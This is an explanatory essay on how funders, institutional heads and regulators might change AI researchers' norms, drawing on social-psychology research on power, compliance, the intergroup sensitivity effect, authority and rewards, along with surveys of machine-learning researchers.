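# When funders, institutional leaders and policymakers can change AI researchers' norms

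## What norms, outsiders and messengers are, and why the question arose

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers can dismiss an outsider's argument about how they should work and still depend on that outsider's money or approval. Government agencies and private donors pay for research, university presidents and company executives decide who has a job, and legislators decide what the law allows. Many of these people have never built an AI system. Norms are the expectations that researchers share about how to behave. Whether outsiders can change them is a question for social psychology as much as for policy, because a person can obey a funder for years without agreeing with it.

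The question became pressing in the mid-2010s, when several prominent people from outside computer science began to warn that very advanced AI could endanger humanity. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, collected some of the replies in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, wrote in 2016 that warnings from the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences, and that they distracted from the discrimination AI was already causing. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared such concerns to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Oren Etzioni, another AI researcher, suggested that AI more than 25 years away did not deserve attention.

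In Baum's account, none of these replies depends on the warnings having come from outsiders. Ng argued that the future is too uncertain to plan for, and Crawford argued that present harms matter more. So we can't tell from them how much it mattered who gave the warnings. They do show that a message can bring money into a field while leading members of the field reject it.

### Norms, groups and messengers

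A norm is a group's shared expectation about what its members do or ought to do. Psychologists call expectations about what members do descriptive norms, and expectations about what they ought to do injunctive norms. AI research in the 2010s had both. Most researchers worked on narrow systems with near-term uses, and a newcomer could expect to do the same, which was a descriptive norm. Many also felt they ought to avoid human-level AI, which was an injunctive norm. Baum cites Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, on the fear that such work would "risk losing our respectability".

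A funder can shift a descriptive norm, meaning what researchers commonly do, just by paying enough of them to do a new kind of work. An injunctive norm, meaning what researchers think they ought to do, has shifted only when they begin to think less of a colleague who ignores it. Publication counts show changes in what researchers do, but surveys, private statements, or observations of what they do once nobody is checking are needed to learn whether they think they ought to do it.

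A person's in-group is the people they count as "us" in a given setting, and everyone else in that setting is the out-group. For a machine-learning researcher who reviews conference papers, the other reviewers are in-group and a legislator who wants to restrict their models is out-group. The boundary depends on the setting, so a professor with many conference publications can be in-group at the conference but out-group among researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from AI systems. AI safety researchers use much the same mathematics and code as other machine-learning researchers, but they have built separate routes to training, funding and publication. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the Alignment Research Center, suggests this is partly because people who expect human-level AI within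 two years may feel they have no time to write papers.

Speakers also have their own view of whether they are insiders. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, asked how a variety of professional cultures might help more people consider themselves "insiders" in debates about AI. Others may still not accept them as insiders. For example, a policy specialist may feel like a colleague of the researchers in the room while they regard her as a visitor.

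A messenger is the person or body that delivers a message. Musk and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, have both warned about advanced AI. Their claims overlap, but to AI researchers they are very different messengers. Psychologists have found that people take criticism of their group worse from an outsider than from a member, and call this the intergroup sensitivity effect.

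Some messengers are also gatekeepers, meaning that a researcher needs their approval for a grant, a job, a publication or access to computing. How much a gatekeeper can demand depends on the researcher's outside option, which is the best alternative they have if they refuse. An engineer with three job offers risks less by ignoring an employer's new policy than a doctoral student with one source of funding does by ignoring a funder's.

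### Baum's extrinsic and intrinsic measures

Before he wrote about the dispute over long-term AI, Baum (2017), in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, distinguished two kinds of measures for promoting that aim. Extrinsic measures impose constraints or incentives on researchers whether or not they share the aim, while intrinsic measures encourage researchers to want it themselves. Laws that forbid a certain design and grants that reward a safer one are both extrinsic. Such measures are generally used on the assumption that designers would otherwise choose differently, so they need ways to check compliance and punish noncompliance. Baum thought that earlier writers had concentrated on extrinsic measures and that intrinsic ones mattered at least as much.

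Baum argues that an extrinsic measure provokes a reaction in the community it governs, and that this reaction can determine whether the measure works. His example of a favourable reaction is the law requiring dog owners to clean up after their dogs, which most owners obey even though the authorities rarely enforce it. His opposite example is a proposed constitutional ban on flag burning in the United States, which some people believe would lead to more flag burning because the act would become a protest against the ban. If AI researchers saw a safety rule as an attack on free inquiry, they might likewise look for ways around it.

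These examples illustrate the mechanism but are weak evidence about AI research. The flag-burning case is a prediction about an unenacted amendment, and dog owners, unlike AI researchers, do not compete for publications or investment. Baum notes that there was little earlier research on promoting beneficial AI, so he drew on other fields such as environmental protection. His claim is best read as a hypothesis. A related idea from psychology is crowding out, in which people's own motivation to do something falls after someone attaches a reward or penalty to it.

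Baum's intrinsic measures include cultivating social norms, framing the message more appealingly, stigmatizing AI that does not benefit society, and using respected messengers, to whom developers are more likely to listen. Stigma is an odd fit for this list, since a researcher may drop a project only to escape the shame. Control over funding also does not guarantee respect, and researchers may respect a colleague who has no budget more than the official who signs the grant.

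*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) reports that Baum suggests working through "allies" that want safe AI, such as car manufacturers and the military, because researchers want to satisfy these organisations in order to get funding and research opportunities. This is close to the puzzle of the outsider with a budget, and it begins to blur Baum's two categories. The review lists allies among his intrinsic approaches, but a researcher who adds a safety feature to keep a car maker's contract is responding to an incentive, which is extrinsic by Baum's definition. The measure becomes intrinsic only if the researcher comes to care about the feature for its own sake, and the contract alone does not guarantee that.

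Another approach in their summary is to have researchers state publicly that they care about safe AI and to remind them when they fall short. Acting against a view they have stated causes discomfort, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance, and this may lead researchers to believe that they do want safe AI. An institution could easily require such a statement, but research going back to experiments in the 1950s gives reason to doubt that a statement made under pressure has the same effect as a voluntary one.

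In the 2018 paper, Baum contrasts an "intellectualist" view, that people should develop AI for its own sake, with a "societalist" view, that they should develop it for its effects on society. He favors the second and quotes Russell, who wanted AI researchers to stop "building pure intelligence for its own sake" and to make concern for consequences part of how they define their work. Baum argues that shifting a whole community is often more effective than persuading its members one by one. He would start with near-term issues such as discrimination and medical safety, which researchers already find credible, and he expects some of those who take them up to become interested in long-term risks later. He also expects societalist norms to last, as norms against slavery and racism have. This expectation relies heavily on the analogy, and those earlier changes took generations and had mass movements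 behind them.

An example in the same paper suggests that a funder can't establish a norm simply by writing it into its rules. The United States National Science Foundation officially judges proposals on both intellectual merit and "broader impacts", meaning the significance of the research for society. Baum reports that scientists and engineers often consider broader impacts less important than intellectual merit, which they value in itself and which gets work into the top journals. Applicants have to address broader impacts, so the requirement can change what they write in a proposal without changing how they rank the two criteria.

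### Sources of power and depth of change

Social psychologists studied this gap between conduct and conviction long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In *The Bases of Social Power* (1959), John French and Bertram Raven defined power as the most influence one party could exert on another, whether or not it exerts all of it. A foundation that has never withdrawn a grant still has the power to do so, and applicants may act with that in mind. French and Raven also described negative control, in which an attempt at influence moves people in the opposite direction, as can happen when it comes from a group they define themselves against.

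They distinguished five bases of power:

- Reward power comes from the ability to give people something they want.
- Coercive power comes from the ability to punish.
- Legitimate power comes from people's belief that someone has a right to direct them.
- Referent power comes from people's wish to be like someone or to belong with them.
- Expert power comes from people's belief that someone knows more than they do about the matter in hand.

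Herbert Kelman, a psychologist at Harvard, studied how deeply influence changes people. *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006) looks back on this work, which began with an experiment published in 1953. Seventh-grade pupils heard a message about comic books that went against their own opinions, then wrote essays giving their views. Kelman pressed one group to support the message, with firm instructions and the promise of an attractive reward, and left another group much freer to choose. The pupils under pressure conformed more in their essays. But questionnaires before and after showed that attitudes changed more in the freer group, even among pupils whose essays had disagreed with the message. This is the reason for doubt about compulsory statements of concern for safety, since pressure may lead people to make such statements while weakening their conviction.

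Kelman came to think that the contrast between public conformity and private belief was too simple, and he distinguished three processes instead. In compliance, people accept influence to gain a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval. In identification, they accept it to maintain a relationship that forms part of how they see themselves, as when a young researcher adopts the standards of an admired supervisor. In internalisation, they accept it because the behaviour fits their own values. The influencer's power typically comes from control over resources in compliance, attractiveness in identification, and credibility in internalisation. Compliance depends on surveillance, and identification depends on the relationship being on the person's mind. Internalised behaviour appears wherever the relevant values apply, although competing values can still override it.

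Kelman tested the scheme in an experiment published in 1958. Black college freshmen heard one of four taped interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. The speaker presented himself as having control over resources, as attractive, as credible, or, for comparison, as low in all three. The students then answered three questionnaires: one under the speaker's surveillance, one with the speaker in mind but not watching, and one with neither. As Kelman had predicted, opinion change depended on surveillance when the speaker controlled resources, on the students having the speaker in mind when he was attractive, and on neither when he was credible.

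The result fits the theory well, but it comes from students who heard a single recording, while a researcher may deal with the same funder for a decade. Kelman later extended the model to long relationships, but acknowledged that he never carried out the systematic series of experiments he had planned. The model is useful here as a test. If a new practice disappears when the grant ends or the inspector leaves, it was probably compliance.

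Neither scheme was about AI. The placements below apply both schemes to it, and a particular funder or regulator may not fit its row well.

| Messenger | Main bases of power | Change they most readily produce | What could deepen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | Reward (grants) and coercive (ending them) | Compliance while the money lasts and the funder checks the work | Expert power, if its staff can convince researchers on the merits |
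| University or company head | Reward and coercive (pay, promotion, dismissal), legitimate (the right to direct staff), sometimes referent | Compliance, or identification where staff admire the head or feel loyal to the institution | An argument from values the staff already hold |
| Regulator | Coercive (fines, bans) and legitimate (the authority of law) | Compliance, often with a sense of obligation | Public reasons that researchers find credible |

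Legitimate power is the hardest to place because the two schemes disagree about it. French and Raven treat it as a separate base of power, while Kelman holds that legitimacy can work through any of his three processes. When people accept an authority's right to make a demand, the authority only has to show that the act is required, not that they would prefer it. Some then obey because of the penalties, some because obedience is part of their role, and some because the demand matches their values. This last group obeys conditionally. In 1976, after the trial of an American officer for the My Lai massacre, Kelman and Lee Hamilton surveyed people in Boston about obedience to orders. The respondents who judged authority by its values were the most willing to disobey orders they considered illegitimate. If AI researchers are similar, those who care most about the purpose of a safety rule may also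 be the first to defy a government they think is misusing the rule.

Kelman also applied his scheme to the conduct of social scientists. He thought government regulation was best suited to protecting research participants from concrete harm, professional standards to governing the relationship between investigator and participant, and public debate over policy to addressing research's effect on society's wider values. On this view, a regulator could reasonably require AI researchers to report an accident, but a norm about which systems should be built at all would need a debate that included researchers.

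### Why "outsider" is a matter of degree

The people in the table are outsiders to different extents. Programme managers at research agencies are often former researchers who know the applicants and once competed for the same grants. The chairs of a large AI conference are usually active researchers, but they act as gatekeepers to authors whose papers they reject. Company heads may come from inside or outside the field. Dario Amodei, who later became chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, co-wrote a 2016 paper on technical problems in AI safety. He says it won praise from people on both sides of the dispute Baum describes. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, came to AI from start-up investing.

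*Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues, 2025) gives some sense of how mixed these careers are. It reports answers from twelve decision makers in North America and Europe, using invented names. "Lindsay", the scientific director of a research institute, had spent several decades as a researcher and worried that nobody yet knows how to control AI smarter than humans. "Cameron", a senator and former entrepreneur, said that he draws on his business experience with every issue and relies on interest groups for detail, though he checks their claims independently. Both have a say over institutions that matter to AI, but only Lindsay could speak to researchers as a colleague. A person's sector also didn't reliably predict their reasoning. An executive at a large technology company reported making some choices for the social good, and an academic weighed projects by cost-effectiveness.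 Because the study relies on twelve people's descriptions of themselves, it can illustrate this variety but cannot measure how common it is.

Membership and control should therefore be assessed separately. Training as a researcher may give a messenger expert and referent power, which Kelman's model links to lasting change, while a budget gives anyone who holds it reward and coercive power. A former researcher who runs a grant programme has both the training and the budget. If such a person changes a norm, we can tell which of the two caused the change only by comparing them with an outsider who had similar money or a respected colleague who had none.

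## How groups and AI researchers respond to outside critics

A funder who tells AI researchers that they neglect safety is criticising a group from outside it. Psychologists have studied this kind of criticism in experiments since the early 2000s, usually with students or members of the public, in groups defined by nationality, religion or field of study. Most of these experiments found the intergroup sensitivity effect, in which people respond more defensively to criticism of their group when it comes from an outsider than when it comes from a member. Psychologists agree less about why this happens, or whether it changes what people do afterwards.

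### The original experiments

Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson named the intergroup sensitivity effect in *It's OK if we say it, but you can't* (2002). They had Australians read scripts in which a speaker from Australia or another country criticized or praised Australia. The readers tolerated an Australian's criticism surprisingly well but became defensive when a foreigner made it. Adelman and Verkuyten note in *Rules of engagement* (2019) that the speaker's origin made no such difference when the comments were positive. Hornsey and colleagues found the same pattern when the group was university students instead of Australians. In a further experiment on the cause, they found that people judged criticism from insiders to be more legitimate and more constructive.

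Hornsey tested whether Australians reject foreigners' criticism because foreigners know less about Australia. His research was published in 2004 and described in a press release from his employer, the University of Queensland, *It's ok if we say it, but no-one else can* (2004). Australians read an interview in which the speaker called their compatriots uncultured, intolerant of Asians and racist toward Aboriginal people. Only 5% strongly disagreed when they believed the speaker was Australian, compared with half when they believed he was English. A foreigner who had lived and worked in Australia for several years met as much defensiveness as one who had never been there.

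*A Further Examination of the Intergroup Sensitivity Effect* (Tan, 2016) describes how people in the 2004 experiments were more likely to believe that criticism was meant constructively when it came from an insider. This belief accounted statistically for the difference in their reactions to insiders and outsiders, while their beliefs about the critic's experience did not. However, people were less open to criticism from a fellow member who seemed to know little about the group.

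Hornsey's results suggest that a decade of funding machine learning would do little to make researchers listen to a programme manager's criticism unless they also believed that the manager wanted their field to do well. The comparison is loose, though, because those results concern the experience of living in a country, which differs from being able to follow a proof or debug a training run.

*Shooting the messenger* (Esposo, Hornsey and Spoor, 2013) varied both who criticised a group and how well they argued. The quality of the argument affected how people responded to insiders but not to outsiders, which the psychologists called "somewhat depressing" for outsiders who want to reform a group. This is a single study of criticism aimed at a nationality. AI researchers assess arguments for a living, often in peer review that hides the author's name, so they may be better at judging an outsider's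 technical criticism on its merits. It is harder to guess whether they would do the same when the criticism is about their own conduct.

### Loyalty to the group, or a rule about who may criticise

Thürmer and McCrea (2021), in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*, argued that most of the classic studies had too few participants to give reliable results, and that the studies relied on ratings participants could give without giving anything up. They ran a larger experiment and registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. Participants read criticism of either their own group or another group, written by either a member of the criticised group or an outsider to it.

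If people react badly to outside critics because they are protecting their own group, bystanders should care less. Thürmer and McCrea expected that only people who identified strongly with the criticised group would give something up to act against the critic. Members of the criticised group did react badly to outside critics, but the effect was even larger among bystanders, in both their ratings and their behaviour. This fits better with the explanation that people follow a general rule against outsiders criticising a group.

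Adelman and Verkuyten had reached a similar conclusion in three experiments with Dutch adults (808, 404 and 369 participants). Respondents read about a man in the city of Gouda who put up a poster saying that either the Dutch or refugees were the problem in the refugee crisis. He had either a Dutch or a Middle Eastern name, and in the last experiment the man with the Middle Eastern name was a former refugee. Respondents agreed more with a man who criticised his own group than with one who criticised the other group, so they were not simply siding with the Dutchman. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement in the first experiment was 3.48 for critics of their own group and 2.94 for critics of the other group, and the later experiments found similar gaps. The differences were modest, and in the second experiment the gap was reliable for the Middle Eastern critic but not for the Dutch one.

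People in these experiments also thought that internal critics were more constructive and better informed, and both beliefs partly explained the gap. This seems to conflict with Hornsey's finding that experience did not matter, possibly because Hornsey told readers how long the critic had lived in the country, while Adelman and Verkuyten asked respondents how well informed he seemed. Someone who dislikes a message may decide afterwards that the speaker is ignorant.

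If the reaction to outside critics comes from loyalty, a funder could expect a fair hearing from researchers whose own work the funder does not criticize, but if the reaction comes from a rule, those researchers may disapprove too. None of these experiments used a critic whose job is to judge the group, such as an inspector or an auditor, and people may well make an exception for such a critic.

### Whether people act on their dislike

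Thürmer and McCrea (2018), in *Beyond motivated reasoning*, argued that bad ratings of outside critics are a poor guide to behaviour when the ratings have no consequences. Across five studies, they found that people also took hostile action against outside critics. In other experiments, people paid more to punish an outsider who had criticised their group than an insider who had made the same criticism.

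The result most relevant to workplaces comes from *Motivated Collective Defensiveness*, in which Thürmer, McCrea and McIntyre gave people individual work and exposed them to criticism of their group. After criticism from an outsider, people put arguing back ahead of finishing their work, even when the work was enjoyable or finishing it brought a reward. Summarising the research programme, Thürmer and McCrea report a total of 656 participants in the experiments on arguing back and 787 in those on punishment. They also cite two larger registered reports, for which a journal reviews the plan before researchers collect the data, with 1,459 and 828 participants. These confirmed the effect but challenged the existing theory of it.

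Participants argued less after an outsider criticized their group, and performed better at their own task, when they could first affirm the group's worth. This gave them another way to defend it. A ministry that wants laboratories to report accidents might therefore do better to acknowledge the field's achievements before listing its failures, though no one in these studies had a duty to report anything.

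### What makes outside criticism easier to accept

In 2008 Hornsey and colleagues tested three ways of softening criticism of a nationality. Some speakers praised the group before criticising it, which made people less defensive toward both insiders and outsiders, so the gap in defensiveness between the two remained. Others also criticised their own group, which made people less defensive toward outsiders. The remaining speakers limited their criticism to part of the group, which did not change defensiveness toward either insiders or outsiders.

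American psychologists tested praise and balance again in a preregistered study published in 2024, using criticism of racial and ethnic groups. They analysed responses from 827 students at two universities in Georgia and one in Texas, after excluding more than a third of participants, many for rushing or failing checks. Each student read an interview with a 27-year-old man who criticised the student's own group. The man belonged either to that group or to another, and in some versions the outsider also offered praise or criticised his own group. The table shows the comments' average rating on qualities such as fairness, legitimacy and constructiveness, on a scale from 1 to 7.

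| Students | Insider | Outsider | Outsider who also criticised his own group | Outsider who praised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 3.88 | 2.40 | 2.79 | 3.24 |
| European American | 4.16 | 3.67 | 3.56 | 4.36 |
| Latino American | 3.83 | 2.44 | 2.60 | 3.61 |

Balance, the more promising strategy in 2008, made no reliable difference for any of the three groups, although the psychologists had predicted that it would remove the effect. One explanation they offer is that the speakers in 2008 admitted that their own country had the same fault, while the speakers in 2024 listed different faults for each group. If so, a senator who criticises AI companies for careless deployment would gain more by admitting that government agencies have done the same than by conceding that Congress is slow.

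In the 2024 study, praise raised the outsider's ratings in all three groups. This is compatible with the 2008 result, in which praise left the gap between insiders and outsiders in place, because the 2024 study had no insider who praised before criticizing. It therefore could not show whether praise would have helped an insider as much. Outsiders can reasonably expect praise to improve how their criticism is received, but these results don't show that it makes up for being an outsider.

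Students in the same study also reported how willing they were to do something about the faults, for example by volunteering with a group that works to prevent prescription drug abuse. Their answers did not differ reliably according to who had criticised them or how. In earlier experiments by Anna Rabinovich and Thomas Morton, however, criticism from outsiders raised people's intentions to act for the environment more than criticism from insiders did, especially when the outsiders blamed the group's norms and values. Rabinovich and Morton attributed this to people worrying about their group's image when outsiders criticise it, but the 2024 study found no sign of this. Both results concern intentions, which people often fail to carry out. But neither suggests that people's dislike of outside criticism makes it useless, and a group may fix the fault even if it resents the critic.

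Outsiders also cannot count on resentment fading while their message remains. Psychologists describe a sleeper effect, in which a message from a distrusted source becomes more persuasive as people forget where it came from. Hiew and Hornsey (2010), in *Does time reduce resistance to out‐group critics?*, looked for this effect among students who had read criticism of their faculty area. Three to four weeks later, the students remembered little of what the critic had said, but the intergroup sensitivity effect, the tendency to resist criticism more when it comes from an outsider, had not shrunk significantly. Outside criticism had also made students favour their own faculty area over others more strongly, and this extra bias did disappear. Grants last much longer than the few weeks studied, so the result does not show how researchers feel about a funder's criticism two years later.

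### Criticising morals or competence

Warnings about AI often accuse a laboratory of a moral failing, such as recklessness, or of incompetence, such as running tests that missed a dangerous failure. Rösler, van Nunspeet and Ellemers (2021), in *Don't tell me about my moral failures but motivate me to improve*, asked whether people take criticism from an outsider better when it concerns their competence rather than their morals. They asked workers recruited online to recall occasions when someone at work had criticised them personally. The insider critics were mostly colleagues in the same job or team, and the outsiders mostly came from other teams or departments. Criticism of competence was typically about working too slowly or making mistakes, and criticism of morality was typically about being dishonest or leaving work to others.

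In the first study, 196 participants reported accepting and acting on criticism from insiders more than from outsiders (averages of 3.93 and 3.24 on a 1-to-7 scale). They also felt more motivated to improve after criticism of their competence than of their morals, but were not significantly more likely to say they had accepted it or changed their behaviour.

The second study had 385 participants, each of whom recalled both kinds of criticism. This time the subject of the criticism affected reported acceptance and change, which averaged 3.42 for competence and 2.86 for morality. Insiders' advantage over outsiders shrank to 3.28 against 3.00 and was no longer statistically significant. Criticising competence gets a better response in general, but it did not help outsiders more than insiders in either study.

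The study relied on people's memories of being criticized, so the criticisms differed in more than their source and subject, and people may have misremembered whether they changed. Rösler and colleagues also found that criticism of morals provoked more guilt and shame, and that people who felt more of these emotions reported more change, so softening the moral charge has a drawback as well as a benefit. Some objections in disputes about AI can only be made in moral terms. If an engineer objects to building a weapon at all, however well it is built, a funder who shares that objection cannot present it as engineering advice.

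### Critics with status or power

Most of these experiments varied only which group the critic belonged to. A foundation president or a minister also has power and status, and people have views about how the powerful should treat the weak. *The David and Goliath Principle* (Jeffries, Hornsey and colleagues, 2012) found that both Western and Chinese participants considered it less acceptable to criticise groups with little power and status than groups with a lot. The Western participants held to this rule more strongly.

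How the rule applies to AI researchers depends on which researchers are being criticised. Staff at a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars look powerful, and the public may enjoy seeing a legislator scold them. Doctoral students who need that legislator's support for a research budget look more like the weaker party. Researchers might also see themselves as the weaker party in a dispute where outsiders see them as the stronger one. The experiments by Jeffries and colleagues examined what observers find permissible, not whether members of a low-status group change after a powerful outsider criticises them.

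Tan tested whether thinking about lacking power changes how people respond to criticism of their group. She sorted participants into artificial groups by whether they supposedly overestimated or underestimated the number of dots in a display. In one experiment, she prompted some of them to think about lacking power before they read criticism of their group. Without the prompt, participants showed the intergroup sensitivity effect, which is greater resistance to criticism from outsiders than from insiders, whether or not they saw the two groups as sharply distinct. With the prompt, the effect was stronger among those who saw a sharp boundary. If this result applied to research funding, researchers who depend on a funder would resist its criticism most when they saw its staff as a clearly separate group. However, this is one experiment in a master's thesis, and the critics in it had no control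 over anything the participants wanted.

None of the experiments described here tested how people respond to a critic who controls their group's rewards. Rösler and colleagues told participants to leave out criticism from a boss or supervisor, the workplace critic who most resembles a funder. Thürmer and colleagues rewarded participants for finishing the work, whether or not they agreed with the critic. The experiments therefore don't show how AI researchers would respond to an outside critic who can also end their grant.

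The result of such an experiment is hard to predict. Researchers who need the money have reason to listen carefully but also to keep their objections to themselves. They also have grounds to suspect a funder's motives, because the funder gains when they adopt its priorities. In Hornsey's experiments, suspicion of motives best explained the reaction to outsiders. The likely danger for a funder is what Kelman called compliance, in which researchers politely agree with criticism that they privately reject and would have openly rejected from a critic without power.

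An audience of peers could counteract the pressure to agree with a funder. In earlier experiments that Tan reviews, students who thought that fellow students would see their answers reacted more negatively to a critic from their own group than students who answered in private did. An AI researcher might therefore appear to agree with an idea in a grant meeting but attack it at a conference, and neither response would reveal much about the researcher's own view. An experiment could separate these pressures by having insiders and outsiders make the same criticism, giving only some of these critics control over a reward, and comparing participants' private and public answers. It would also need to follow participants after the reward was gone.

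Tan reports that people stop favouring a critic from their own group when that critic is a newcomer or seems weakly committed to it. If a professor leaves for a government post, for example, her former colleagues may start to see her as an official. Tan also reports that outsiders do better when they speak of "we" and appeal to a wider group that includes both sides. A funder who is not a machine-learning researcher might still speak as a fellow scientist, if researchers accept that description.

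### Whom AI researchers trust

The participants in these experiments were students, members of the public and workers in many occupations. The closest evidence on AI researchers comes from surveys. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked 524 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences how much they trusted various bodies to shape AI in the public interest. Respondents had high trust in international and scientific organisations, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in national militaries, Chinese technology companies and Facebook (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021).

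Researchers trusted international organisations more than militaries, although both are outside the machine-learning community, so being an outsider evidently did not prevent trust. The ranking fits better with the idea that motives matter, because researchers can more easily believe that an international body means well than that a military or a foreign competitor does. Trust also did not follow funding, since international bodies pay for little AI research and armed forces have paid for a great deal. A military sponsor in 2019 could therefore fund work in a field whose members, on average, did not trust it to serve the public.

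Those answers predate ChatGPT and the political fights over AI that followed. The Pew Research Center surveyed about a thousand AI experts in the United States for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). More than half had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, and more than half had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use it responsibly. Experts at universities were more doubtful about the companies than those in the private sector, which would be expected if people come to see their employer as part of their in-group. The questions and sample differ from those of 2019, so the two surveys cannot show whether trust fell.

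### Which AI safety texts researchers liked

In 2022, Vael Gates and Collin Burns published a small pilot study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* They paid 28 researchers who had published at one or more of three large machine-learning conferences to go through a set of introductions to AI safety and rate how much they liked each one, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. The researchers preferred material aimed at a machine-learning audience, which tended to come from machine-learning researchers and to be more technical and less philosophical.

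The most popular item was a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, on how AI systems change in kind as they grow. The least popular were an essay by Ajeya Cotra on why it may be hard to make modern AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend, and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power. Cotra and Carlsmith both worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation then among the leading funders of AI safety research. The intergroup sensitivity effect might explain why the work by a funder's staff was less popular.

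The design can't show that the researchers were reacting to the source, because each author wrote a different text. The researchers may have disliked the philosophy, the format or the conclusion instead. Gates's own talk came second, although Gates had trained in cognitive science, and a talk by Paul Christiano, who had done influential machine-learning research, came sixth of the eight. With 28 readers, a few different opinions could have changed the order. A test of the source's effect would give all the researchers the same text, and tell half that a colleague wrote it and half that a foundation did, much as Hornsey and colleagues did with the Australians.

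Even a much larger study of this kind would provide little evidence about norms. A researcher can find an essay compelling and still return to the work that wins promotion. She may trust the United Nations to govern AI in the public interest but ignore its recommendations on how to run her laboratory. She can give either answer in a survey without having to change anything she does. Most researchers in a field could also privately like a safety proposal but go on neglecting it because each believes the others think it foolish. It would be more useful to ask researchers whether they think their colleagues take the proposal seriously.

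## What authority, payment and committed minorities do to norms

When AI researchers neglect a safety proposal only because each thinks the others find it foolish, an outsider could change their behavior just by correcting that belief. Psychologists have tested whether an authority can do this, though not with AI researchers. Other experiments have examined what happens when someone pays people to do something, and when a small group refuses to follow an established custom.

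### Authority and what people think others accept

In June 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled in favour of same-sex marriage. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, distinguished how the ruling might have changed Americans' own attitudes from how it might have changed their perception of what other Americans accepted. In a controlled experiment, presenting a favourable ruling as likely led participants to see more support for gay marriage around them and to become more supportive themselves.

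Tankard and Paluck then surveyed 1,063 people in five waves before and after the actual ruling. Perceived support rose after the ruling, but personal attitudes did not change, and a separate dataset showed the same pattern. According to Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?*, the immediate jump in perceived support was twice as large as the rise in personal support over the previous 15 years. The jump occurred among both liberals and conservatives.

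The experiment and the survey gave similar results for perceived norms but not for attitudes. The survey probably gives better evidence on attitudes, because it followed people for months through a real decision, while an experiment can pick up a reaction that soon fades. The survey's weakness is that everyone in the country lived through the same ruling. Americans also saw celebrations and heavy news coverage that summer, so the Court's authority may not explain the whole jump.

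A national average can also hide opposite trends. Eric Hehman, a psychologist at McGill University, and his colleagues compared states that legalised same-sex marriage themselves with the 15 that did not. McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S.* says that bias declined more sharply in the states that legalised it themselves. Inverse reported that bias in the other 15 had been falling before the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling and rose after it. Hehman suspected that people there saw the federal decision as a threat to their values, but said that the data could not explain the backlash. The two sets of states also differed in many ways before the ruling. Still, the pattern resembles the response to outside critics and suggests that a university's own rule might meet less resistance than the same rule from a ministry.

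A court ruling may change perceived norms because people trust the court to know which way opinion is moving. Researchers have less reason to treat a funder's decision this way, since they learn from it mainly what the funder wants. A law has what French and Raven called legitimate power, but it is poor evidence that researchers themselves disapprove of the conduct it forbids. They would learn more about their colleagues' views from a decision by a panel of working researchers or a published survey of the field. These would also have to be accurate. Support for same-sex marriage had in fact grown before the 2015 ruling, whereas if a funder announced a consensus that did not exist, researchers could find out by asking their colleagues.

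### Payment and the motivation people already have

Payment can change what people do while it lasts. In *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971), Edward Deci studied what they do after it ends. He measured intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake, by watching how people spent their time when they were alone and free to choose.

In his first experiment, 24 participants worked on a puzzle that involved assembling blocks into set shapes. Each came to three sessions on different days. Partway through the first and last sessions, the experimenter left the room for a while and secretly timed how long each person kept working on the puzzle instead of reading magazines or doing something else. One group earned $1 for each puzzle solved in the second session, then learned that there was no money to pay them in the third. In that last session,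 they spent much less free time on the puzzle than they had in the first. The group that was never paid also spent less free time on it, but the drop was smaller.

Deci's second experiment compared two teams of four headline writers at a college newspaper. He paid one team 50 cents a headline for three weeks and then stopped. The team that was never paid continued to get faster, while the team that had lost its pay improved little. In the third experiment, Deci repeated the puzzle sessions with praise instead of money, and the praised group kept its interest while the comparison group's declined.

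These are weak results for such a famous paper. The difference in the first experiment was only marginally significant, and any other difference between the two teams of four could explain the result of the second. Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico (2019) concede in *Beyond Reinforcement* that journals would very likely reject Deci's paper today, even though Richard Ryan spent decades developing Deci's theory with him. They credit the paper's influence to its method and its idea, which was that people who work for a reward stop seeing themselves as the source of what they do, and so lose some of the satisfaction that kept them at it. Praise can avoid this by showing people that they are good at the task. In experiments published in 1972, Deci found that money did no harm when people received it just for turning up, rather than for solving puzzles.

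Psychologists then argued for decades about how general the effect was. Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined about 100 experiments in a 1994 meta-analysis and concluded that rewards do not generally reduce intrinsic motivation. In *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation* (1996), they accepted one exception. People who are promised a tangible reward regardless of how well they perform may spend slightly less free time on the task once the reward stops, though they like it as much as before.

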